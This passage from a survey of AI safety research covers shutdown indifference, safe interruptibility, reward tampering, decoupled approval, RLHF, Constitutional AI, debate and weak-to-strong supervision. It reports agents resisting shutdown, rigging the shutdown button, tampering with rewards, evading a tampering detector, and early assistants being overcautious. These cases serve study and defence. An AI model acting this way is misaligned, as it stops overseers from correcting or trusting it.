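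*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examined a simpler form of compensation, which gives the agent a reward equal to what it expects at the moment it reaches the button. The agent may still do better by taking a route that avoids the button.

Soares and colleagues found two defects in their own version. One is that the agent has no reason to make the machines it builds or controls obey shutdown commands. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site, and leaving out the shutdown feature raises the value of normal operation by 1 but lowers the value of shutdown by 1,000. The correction $f$ then rises by 1,001, so the agent gains 1 even if the programmers press the button. It will accept any loss in the value of shutdown for any gain in the value of normal operation, which violates the fourth condition. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* gives the example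 of an agent in charge of drones, which would give up nothing to ensure that they land safely after a shutdown.

The other defect is that the agent can gain by arranging for the button to be pressed when it gets bad news. Suppose $U_N$ gives 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the toss, it expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so $\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}]$ is 10, and the correction gives the agent 10 after tails as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, which violates the third condition. For the same reason, it has an incentive to interfere with programmers who would shut it down after what it counts as good news.

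Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might fix the coin-toss problem. They expected the machinery problem to be harder, because the method centers on compensating the agent for shutdown. They also pointed out that nobody had defined safe shutdown. An agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people by stopping immediately, but if it is allowed to dismantle everything first, it could stay active for days.

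Progress after that was slow. According to *Human Control* (2023), no algorithm developed by then met all the conditions. The paper also describes a variant, causal indifference, that does give an agent reasons to stay ready for shutdown and to avoid building agents that ignore shutdown. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) reports a method that meets four of the five conditions, with an extension for the one about new agents. One step at a time, the agent pursues the reward it predicts it would get if it could block changes to its goal without penalty, so it gains nothing by actually blocking them. The method produced corrigible behaviour in gridworlds and, through prompts, in language models.

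### Interrupting an agent while it learns

Unlike the agent in the 2015 model, which already knows what its actions lead to, a reinforcement learner has to find out by trial and error, so interruptions can distort what it learns even if it has no concept of an off-switch. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates this with a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important job of carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, which earns it nothing. The reward function is correct, but the interruptions make outdoor work look less valuable than it is, and the robot may learn to stay indoors.

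Their remedy starts by treating an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's behaviour and not as an event in its environment. In state $s$, the agent takes action $a$ with probability

$$\theta_t I(s)\, \pi^{INT}(a \mid s) + \bigl(1 - \theta_t I(s)\bigr)\, \pi(a \mid s)$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's own policy, $\pi^{INT}$ is the behaviour the operators impose (such as stopping), and $I(s)$ is a setting between 0 and 1 for how readily the agent gives way to an interruption in that state. The factor $\theta_t$ limits how often interruptions take effect. Both are part of the agent, and their product is the probability that a press of the button takes effect, not the probability that somebody presses it. $\theta_t$ has to start below 1, since an agent that operators always interrupt in the same place never finds out what lies beyond it, and it rises towards 1 over time. Safe interruptibility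 is the property that being interrupted does not teach an agent to seek or avoid interruption. In the formal definition, $\pi$ must converge on the best behaviour for a world in which no further interruptions will happen.

Whether an algorithm has this property depends on how it updates its Q-values. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both adjust the Q-value of the latest action towards a target:

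$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{next})$$

Here $s'$ is the new state. Q-learning's target uses the best action available there, whatever the agent does next. This makes it off-policy, meaning it can learn the value of the best policy while following another. An interruption changes which states the agent visits but not the target, so Q-learning is already safely interruptible, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Sarsa is on-policy and uses $a_{next}$, the action the agent actually takes. If an operator forces that action, the Q-values reflect the reward lost to the interruption.

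Orseau and Armstrong constructed a world with two states and a discount factor of 0.5 to prove that interruptions can change what Sarsa learns. The agent can stay in the first state and earn 0.9 per step, or move to the second and earn 1 per step. Operators interrupt it only in the second state, and an interruption sends it back with no reward. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, moving is worth less than 1.75, and Sarsa learns to stay in the first state. A small change to Sarsa fixes this by making the update use an action drawn from the agent's own policy, even if an operator forced a different one.

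The guarantee depends on how the operators intervene. In the off-switch gridworld that Leike and colleagues built a year later, an interruption freezes the agent in a corridor for the rest of the episode while it loses a point per step. The agent has a 50% chance of being frozen each time it enters the corridor, unless it takes a longer path over a button that disables the interruption mechanism. Because freezing is part of this environment, an agent with perfect Q-values presses the button.

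Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether every algorithm can easily be made safe to interrupt. Their example was policy search, which adjusts the policy directly without first learning Q-values. OpenAI later used a policy-gradient method, which is a type of policy search, to train language models on human feedback. Another open question was how to handle scheduled interruptions. If operators switch a robot off at 2 a.m. every night, it should put down what it is carrying beforehand, but an agent that acts as if it will never be interrupted has no reason to do so.

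The largest gap concerns agents that plan. Yudkowsky (2017) pointed out in *Interruptibility* that the method changes only what an agent learns after an interruption. It doesn't help with an agent that works out in advance that it must keep running to achieve its goal. Such an agent would also have no reason to preserve the code that makes it interruptible. Orseau and Armstrong proved a theorem about an idealised planner that learns to act well in any deterministic computable world, but no real computer could run this planner. They also treated interruptions as part of the agent, so the planner's model of the world leaves them out. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a planner that understands what the button would do to its own future actions.

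### Which incentives lead to tampering?

Resisting shutdown is one way for an agent to interfere with the people and machinery that control it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analysed interference with the reward and distinguished two forms. An agent tampers with the reward function if it changes the program that computes its reward or the feedback that trains that program. It tampers with the function's inputs if it leaves the program intact but feeds it false information. For example, a self-driving car might exploit a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination.

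Researchers used causal influence diagrams to find out which designs give an agent a reason to resist interruption or tamper with its rewards. In these diagrams, arrows connect the agent's decisions, its rewards and other variables to show what can affect what. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to one of its rewards. A diagram can therefore rule an incentive out but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow shows only that an effect is possible.

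In a diagram of an agent whose reward function can change while it runs, a square $A_1$ represents the agent's first action, a circle $S_2$ the next state of the world, and a diamond $R_2$ the next reward. Arrows lead from $A_1$ to $S_2$ and from $S_2$ to $R_2$. The designers intend the agent to get reward along this path, by improving the world. But the agent may also be able to edit the reward function or avoid the person who updates it, so another arrow leads from $A_1$ to a circle $\Theta_2$, the version of the reward function that will be running at the next step. Because $\Theta_2$ also affects $R_2$, an arrow connects them, and the agent can increase its reward along the path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$ without improving the world.

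One solution is to have the agent judge its plans by the reward function it has now. At step $k$, an ordinary agent maximises the first of these sums and the redesigned agent maximises the second:

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

This removes the arrow from $\Theta_2$ to $R_2$. If the current reward function rewards only diamonds, the agent gains nothing by rewriting it to reward rocks too, because the agent evaluates that plan with the current function.

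A longer path remains, $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$. The next version of the reward function will guide the agent's next action $A_2$, and so affect the later state $S_3$, which the agent evaluates using the present version. An agent that takes this into account has an incentive to keep its present reward function and avoid correction. Designers can also remove this path by having the agent plan as if its present function would guide all its future actions.

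Everitt and colleagues worked out how the best policy for each design would behave in a gridworld. The designers want diamonds, but the agent starts with a reward function that rewards it for rocks. The agent can correct the function by visiting the user, and can also change it by stepping on certain tiles.

| Design | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Makes both rocks and diamonds pay, then collects both |
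| Judges plans by the present function, expects later changes to affect its actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Judges plans by the present function, ignores later changes | Accepts the correction and collects diamonds |

The agent in the last row resembles one that ignores interruptions, and Everitt and colleagues took the idea from Orseau and Armstrong. They suggested that Q-learning may naturally ignore later changes and that some versions of Sarsa may take them into account. But *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) found that whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy doesn't reliably predict how an agent responds when something overrides its actions. For example, one generalisation of Sarsa eventually behaves like Q-learning.

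This design has a drawback similar to the machinery problem in utility indifference. An agent that ignores changes to its reward function will let its user correct the function, but it also has no incentive to protect the function from accidental damage. Designers have to decide which matters more. The analysis also assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. That assumption fails if, for example, other agents can inspect the function, because the agent might then change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

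Tampering with inputs needs a different remedy. In another version of the gridworld, the agent can tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera. If the reward depends on what the camera shows, the agent is rewarded for the pictures. Basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world can prevent this, because those beliefs can distinguish pictures from diamonds. But the reward function then has to interpret the beliefs correctly, and the agent could still exploit any errors in that interpretation.

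None of these designs helps people choose a good reward function. The results also concerned ideal agents represented in diagrams, and Everitt and colleagues named practical algorithms and experiments as the next step.

### REALab

Most simulators can't show reward tampering because they deliver the reward through a channel the agent can't alter. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind project that included Everitt and Krakovna, put the reward inside the simulated world. A pair of blocks on the floor stores each reward value as the distance between them along one axis. The agent learns from the blocks' readings, and it can push, carry or throw the blocks. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, while moving the other corrupts every later reading. The researchers kept a separate record of the true reward to score the agent.

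In the main task, the agent walks around a room collecting small apples worth 1 each. It can also stand on a sensor to unlock a door and reach a large apple worth 10. Reaching the large apple ends the episode, so the best strategy is to collect the small apples first. An ordinary reinforcement learner ignored the apples, walked straight to some blocks and moved them.

### Decoupled approval

The same team tested a remedy in REALab. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) replaced rewards with approval, a supervisor's rating of how good an action is given its long-term consequences. Because the rating already accounts for the future, the agent doesn't plan ahead and picks the action with the highest expected approval at each step. This removes the incentive to walk across the room to tamper later, but the agent can still gain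 by tampering if it can do so with a single action.

Decoupling addresses that remaining incentive. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, $a$, and asks the supervisor to rate the other, $k$. It uses the rating to make $k$ more or less likely in future.

Suppose the agent works half the time and tampers half the time. The supervisor rates working 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 100 to whatever rating the agent sees. If the agent asks about the action it is taking, it sees a rating of 100 for tampering and 1 for working. With decoupling, the agent is tampering during half of its questions about each action, which adds an average of 50 to both ratings. Working then averages 51 and tampering 50, so working is still rated 1 higher.

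The general proof is short. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the true rating and $c$ the amount that tampering adds. The average update to the policy is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\delta(s,k) + c)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\bigr]$$

where $\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)$ is the direction of change that makes $k$ more likely. The last term splits into a product because $c$ depends on $a$ and not on $k$. Its second factor is always zero, since raising the probability of one action must lower the probability of others. Only the true ratings affect the average update.

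Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10. These are their results on the apple task:

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
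| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Trained on secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so 6% is roughly the rate of accidental disturbance. The policy-gradient version of decoupled approval matched that rate, but most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from approval alone. Decoupling accounted for the further drop from 18% to 6% with policy gradients and from 26% to 12% with Q-learning.

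The comparison also favours the approval agents, because their supervisor was a neural network that had already learned the task from secure rewards. The training runs took about 100 million steps, far more than people could rate. Each result averages only two runs, although the approval agents' tampering rates varied little between them.

The detector's failure supports what Soares and colleagues said about penalties in 2015. The detector, a network trained to recognise tampering, fired in 98% of episodes when tested on an ordinary agent it hadn't seen before. But an agent trained against the detector learned to spin between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

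The proof for decoupled approval assumes that tampering raises the ratings of all actions equally. Uesato and colleagues thought this assumption too strong for many real settings, because some actions may raise their own ratings. For instance, an assistant that flatters its user may improve the user's opinion of flattery. They suspected that the method could tolerate some of this effect but did not prove it.

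Decoupled approval combines the two research agendas. It addresses one defined failure, and it trains agents on human evaluations, building on Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents. It protects the supervisor's ratings from interference but does not make them correct. The supervisor has to foresee the long-term effects of each action, including actions the agent asks about but never takes. To help with this, Uesato and colleagues suggested two methods of scalable oversight that Christiano and Amodei had helped to develop: amplification, in which the AI system assists its own supervisor, and debate, which structures a task so that the supervisor has less to judge.

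## How does learning from human feedback work, and what was built on it?

People could not have rated the millions of actions in the decoupled-approval experiments. RLHF gets around this limit by training a separate network, the reward model, to predict which outputs people would prefer. Those predictions then serve as the reward. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers extended this method from simulated robots to commercial chatbots. It still requires people who can tell good output from bad, and the methods proposed in 2018 for harder tasks have been tested much less.

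### Learning a reward from comparisons

Reward models are usually trained on comparisons. A person sees a prompt $x$ and two outputs, $y_A$ and $y_B$, and chooses the better one. Asking for a score would be more direct, but Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores. In their tests with artificial tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as scores.

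The reward model gives each output a number, $r(x,y)$. A formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns two of these numbers into a probability:

$$P(y_A \succ y_B) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_A)}}{e^{r(x,y_A)} + e^{r(x,y_B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_B))}}$$

The symbol $\succ$ means a person prefers the output on its left. Chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

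Suppose the prompt asks for a summary of an email. Summary A mentions the deadline and summary B leaves it out. A partly trained reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a person chooses A is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. Training then minimises

$$\text{loss} = -\log P(y_{\text{chosen}} \succ y_{\text{rejected}})$$

If the person chooses A, the loss is $-\ln 0.73 = 0.31$. If the person chooses B, it is $-\ln 0.27 = 1.31$. Training then raises the chosen option's score relative to the other's. The lower the predicted probability of that choice, the larger the adjustment, which is proportional to 0.27 after a choice of A and to 0.73 after a choice of B.

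Only differences between scores matter. Adding 100 to every score would change nothing, so researchers usually shift the scores to give some reference outputs an average of 0. The formula also treats disagreement as noise. If 73% of people want the deadline in the summary and the rest strongly prefer brevity, the reward model learns the same gap of 1 as it would if everybody slightly preferred A. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) criticised reducing many people's wishes to a single function. They also pointed out that developers had rarely released their reward models or evaluated them rigorously, which made it hard for outsiders to see whose values a chatbot had learned.

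### Training the policy

A language model is already a policy in the sense used for robots. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually PPO, adjusts the model so that its outputs get higher scores. The full reward normally includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

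Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training produces output $y$, $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the original model would produce it, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. An output that has become ten times as likely receives a penalty of $\beta \ln 10$, or about $2.3\beta$. The average of the logarithm over the outputs of the model in training is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

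The penalty keeps the outputs varied and close to those the reward model learned from. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) showed why the second purpose matters by training summarisers with penalties of different strengths. A little optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries, but with more, people liked them less, and eventually the summaries it scored higher tended to be worse.

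For a fixed reward model, the best policy has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In the email example, suppose the original model writes summary A 10% of the time and summary B 90% of the time, and A scores 1 point higher. With $\beta = 1$, A's share rises only to 23%. With $\beta = 0.25$ it rises to 86%, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the model almost never writes B. When $\beta$ is small, a small difference in score, which may be an error, can therefore almost completely determine which summary the model writes.

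Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford rearranged this formula in 2023. Their method, direct preference optimisation, treats $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_0)$ as the reward, puts it into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. It needs no separate reward model or reinforcement-learning algorithm, and many developers have adopted it.

### Simulated robots and Atari games

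Christiano and colleagues tested learning from human comparisons on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, spending three to five seconds on each pair. During this process, the reward model kept learning from their answers, and the agent kept learning from the reward model's predictions. The agent never received the reward built into the game or simulator.

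On the robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. The Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 comparisons. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human feedback did better than one trained with the same algorithm on the true reward, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human feedback never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

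The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, which would be hard to define in a reward function. The training took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. For a typical Atari run, they estimated about $36 of labour at the US minimum wage and $25 of computing. The main practical doubt about the approach had been whether human feedback would be affordable, and these figures showed that it was. The evidence was weaker than the range of tasks suggests, because each result with human feedback came from a single run, and the researchers supplied the feedback themselves for two of the robot tasks and for all the new behaviours.

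They also tried collecting all the comparisons at the beginning. The reward model then captured only part of the goal, and the agents learned to earn its reward without achieving the rest. Some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so their rallies went on indefinitely. Later projects also collected new comparisons as their models changed.

### Style and summaries

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Labellers chose the best of four continuations of a passage from a book. They preferred the model tuned on 5,000 such choices to the original 88% of the time when the aim was a happy style and 86% of the time when it was vivid description.

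After training on 60,000 human choices, the model produced summaries that labellers preferred to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But it mostly copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit and 98% for news. Labellers liked the source's first three sentences even better than the model's summaries. The researchers had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and a copied sentence is quick to check. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labellers had measured something other than the quality the researchers wanted.

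Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2019 paper, responded by working much more closely with the labellers. They wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and monitored agreement. Labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The team used about 65,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters. People preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only been trained to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

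Longer summaries accounted for part of this advantage, but a model with 6.7 billion parameters still won about 65% of comparisons after a correction for length. It also summarized news articles well without any training on them. The improvement took thousands of hours of labelling, and the final stage of training took the equivalent of 320 days on one graphics processor.

### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from one task to almost anything a customer might type. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time, had learned to predict the next word on web pages, which is different from following an instruction. Their procedure for turning it into InstructGPT became the standard description of RLHF:

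1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 comparisons. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned from these.
3. PPO trained the language model against the reward model on about 31,000 prompts from customers, with a penalty for drifting from the model produced by the first step.

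Training this way made the model worse at some standard language tests. The researchers reversed most of this decline by mixing in updates on the kind of text GPT-3 was originally trained on.

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT produced about a quarter less toxic output than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but it showed no significant improvement on tests of social bias.

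The results held up with labellers who had produced none of the training data, which is some evidence against overfitting to individuals, although the new labellers came from the same contracting firms. Ouyang and colleagues described the result only as alignment with a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers. They asked labellers to put helpfulness first during training, even for potentially harmful requests, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

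### Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant

A month later, Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI researchers, published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which made harmlessness a training target too. The study collected two datasets from crowdworkers' conversations with models of up to 52 billion parameters. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked for assistance and picked the better of two replies. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. The first round produced about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.

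Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A reward model trained on only one dataset did much worse than chance on the other, because a refusal is harmless but unhelpful. Larger reward models trained on both datasets handled the conflict better. Early versions of the assistant were still too cautious, for example recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this partly to the data, because crowdworkers had always chosen the worse reply to a harmful request. The comparisons therefore showed the model what to avoid but contained few examples of a thoughtful refusal.

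Bai and colleagues also tested how far a reward model could be trusted. They split the comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one to train the assistant and the other as a check. The two models gave similar scores up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first gave higher scores than the second, a sign that the assistant was exploiting errors particular to the first. This gap appeared later with larger reward models. The penalty for drift did little to prevent it because Bai and colleagues set its weight at 0.001, and they thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

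They relied instead on fresh data. For about five weeks, they retrained the reward model and the assistant roughly weekly, and crowdworkers compared outputs from the newest versions. In a controlled test with equal amounts of data, people clearly preferred the assistant trained on data that included these newer comparisons. Training also improved the larger models' scores on most language tests but lowered the small models' scores. Companies can easily adopt safety training that also improves the product, which helps explain the shift toward learning from human feedback.

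### Constitutional AI

Human labels for harmful content are costly, and collecting them exposes people to unpleasant material. They are also hard to inspect, because nobody can read tens of thousands of comparisons and summarize them. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human harmlessness labels with a short list of written principles and a language model's judgements based on them.

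The procedure has two phases. In the first, the researchers gave a model trained only to be helpful a prompt designed to elicit something harmful, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. The model usually complied. They then prompted it to criticise its answer using a principle, and to rewrite the answer accordingly. They repeated this four times per prompt for about 183,000 prompts, drawing at random from 16 principles. They then trained a fresh model to imitate the rewritten answers.

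The second phase is the same as RLHF, except that a language model replaces people in comparing answers to harmful prompts. The new model writes two answers to each of these prompts, and another language model uses a principle to estimate the probability that each answer is the better one. The reward model learns from these estimates and from about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

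Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human harmlessness labels, and about as helpful. It was almost never evasive and usually explained its objections. But for these tests, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one, whereas the older human labels had probably rewarded evasion. Some of the advantage may therefore come from better instructions rather than from replacing people with a model.

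The written criticisms added little in large models, where asking for a rewrite without one worked about as well. Many of the criticisms were also inaccurate or overstated. Too much training led the assistant to use a new kind of boilerplate, telling people they were "valid, valued, and cared for". People still supplied the principles and all the helpfulness labels, but Bai and colleagues had shown that a model could take over much of the judging, as long as it could recognise the harm in question.

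### Three proposals for tasks people cannot judge

A person can compare two summaries of a Reddit post after reading the post. Comparing two plans for a national transport system is much harder, and a model trained on such comparisons would learn to make plans that look good, whether or not they are good. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind proposed three ways to extend human judgement, all of which use AI systems to help the person judging.

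Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification. It trains a model $X$ to answer questions as follows:

1. A person receives a hard question and breaks it into easier ones. Copies of $X$ answer these, and the person combines their answers.
2. A second model learns to imitate the person's part of this work, which saves human time.
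3. The second model and the copies of $X$ answer many more questions together.
4. $X$ learns to give the same answers directly, without breaking the question up.

The cycle then repeats with the improved $X$. At first $X$ answers at random, so the person correctly answers only the questions they could have answered alone. Once $X$ has learned to answer those, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones. The method depends on several copies of $X$ doing better together than one copy, and on people being able to break the questions that matter into smaller ones. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, a 2020 survey of such schemes, describes a version in which the person also inspects the model during training, with the model's help.

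The first experiments used five computational puzzles, such as finding the shortest distance between two points in a network of 64. $X$ learned them almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to divide a question, while the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program replaced the person who would divide the questions, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments did not show whether people could break down real problems.

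Debate helps a person judge a model's answer by having an opponent challenge it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a version in which two copies of a model receive a question and each states an answer. The copies then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Each copy is trained to win. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

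Their example of counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge could settle a hard question. Alice states how many primes there are below a million and how many lie in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds the dispute concerns a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect players, a judge limited to quick checks could decide any problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time.

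Their experiment was much simpler. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. With six random pixels, it identified 59.4% of digits. When two debaters, each arguing for a different digit, took turns choosing the pixels, accuracy rose to 88.9%. With four pixels, it rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. The debaters could not fake the pixels, however, and Irving and colleagues noted that debate needs some evidence that cannot be faked.

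The agenda that Leike, Krueger and their co-authors set out the same year included recursive reward modelling, which repeats RLHF on increasingly difficult tasks. Suppose a user wants a model that writes novels but has no time to read thousands of drafts. The user trains simpler assistants with ordinary RLHF, such as one that summarises the plot and another that checks the prose, then uses them to compare drafts and train the novel-writing model. If a task is too hard to judge even with these assistants, the user trains better assistants first. The agenda's assumption that judging is easier than doing has to hold at every level, and errors in the early assistants can carry over to later ones.

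Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI ran an early test of this kind of help in 2022. They trained language models to write criticisms of summaries, and people who read the criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people working alone.

### Sandwiching and weak-to-strong generalisation

These proposals are hard to test because nobody can grade answers that no human is able to check. Sandwiching avoids this problem by using a task on which a model knows more than the participants but less than experts. The participants try to get correct answers from the model, and researchers judge how well they did by comparing the results with the experts' answers.

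Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic ran a simple version in 2022. Participants answered difficult exam questions, and questions about long texts they had little time to read, while chatting with a language model they knew was unreliable. They did better with the model than either they or the model did alone. This was encouraging, but the experiment didn't test a deliberately deceptive model.

Early tests of debate with human judges gave conflicting results. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues gave judges arguments for competing answers to questions about short stories, and the arguments did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that debate did help judges on questions from the same collection. Its debaters were people who could read the story and quote from it, while its judges could not read it. Judges were right 84% of the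 time after a debate and 74% of the time after talking to a single adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. The paper attributes the different result to longer debates, a larger gap in knowledge between debaters and judges, and the judges' freedom to ask questions.

Weak-to-strong generalisation approaches the problem without any help for the judge. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI asked in 2023 whether a strong model could learn the right behaviour from a supervisor that makes many mistakes. They trained a small model on a task, used its error-prone answers to train a large model, and compared the result with a large model trained on correct answers. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the large model recovered:

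$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{strong model with weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model with correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

If the weak model scores 60%, the strong model trained on its labels 75% and the strong model trained on correct labels 90%, the strong model trained on weak labels has recovered half the gap. In the experiments, large models consistently outperformed their supervisors. GPT-4 supervised by a model at the level of GPT-2 came close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks, with an added loss term that let it disagree confidently with its supervisor. It recovered far less of the gap when predicting human preferences, which is what a reward model does. Burns and colleagues took this as a warning that RLHF might scale poorly to models more capable than people.

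*EnsemW2S* (2024) improved the supervision by combining several weak models token by token. But a small model's mistakes may be easier to overcome than a person's. If a strong model can predict its supervisor's mistakes, it may learn to reproduce them.

### Where these methods stand in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, human comparisons were one source of reward among several. For mathematics and programming, developers increasingly use a program to determine the reward, by comparing an answer with the known solution or running the code against tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek described this method in unusual detail in its January 2025 paper on the model R1. An experimental version learned to reason through reinforcement learning with rewards only for correct answers and proper formatting, and its accuracy on a demanding mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. DeepSeek avoided learned reward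 models for this version because it expected the policy to exploit them. It did use them in the final stage of training the finished model, to make it helpful and harmless on questions without a checkable answer.

AI feedback has also spread. Anthropic published a much longer constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and said Claude uses it to generate training data, including rankings of possible responses. The leading companies don't publish what share of their training after the initial text-prediction stage depends on each kind of reward, so outsiders can't tell how much human preference data they still use. The published methods suggest that human preference data matters most for qualities such as tone, usefulness and judgement about risky requests, where people must at least set the standard.

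Research on debate has moved from human debaters to trained models. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained models to debate copies of themselves on questions about stories the judge could not see. The judge, another language model, answered more accurately after the debaters were trained. Its accuracy did not improve when a single model was trained to persuade it without an opponent, which suggests that the opponent matters, not just the speaker's skill.

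The paper also describes the main theoretical obstacle, which Barnes and Christiano had found in 2020 when people debated physics problems. A dishonest debater can build a long, complicated argument with a flaw somewhere in it, and the honest debater may be unable to give a short rebuttal. Bob always knows which half is wrong in the prime-number example, but here he may know only that the conclusion is wrong. In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a form of debate in which the honest side can win without finding the flaw, provided the argument doesn't depend too sensitively on small changes in the probabilities of its steps. They proved this mathematically but have not yet tested it with people.

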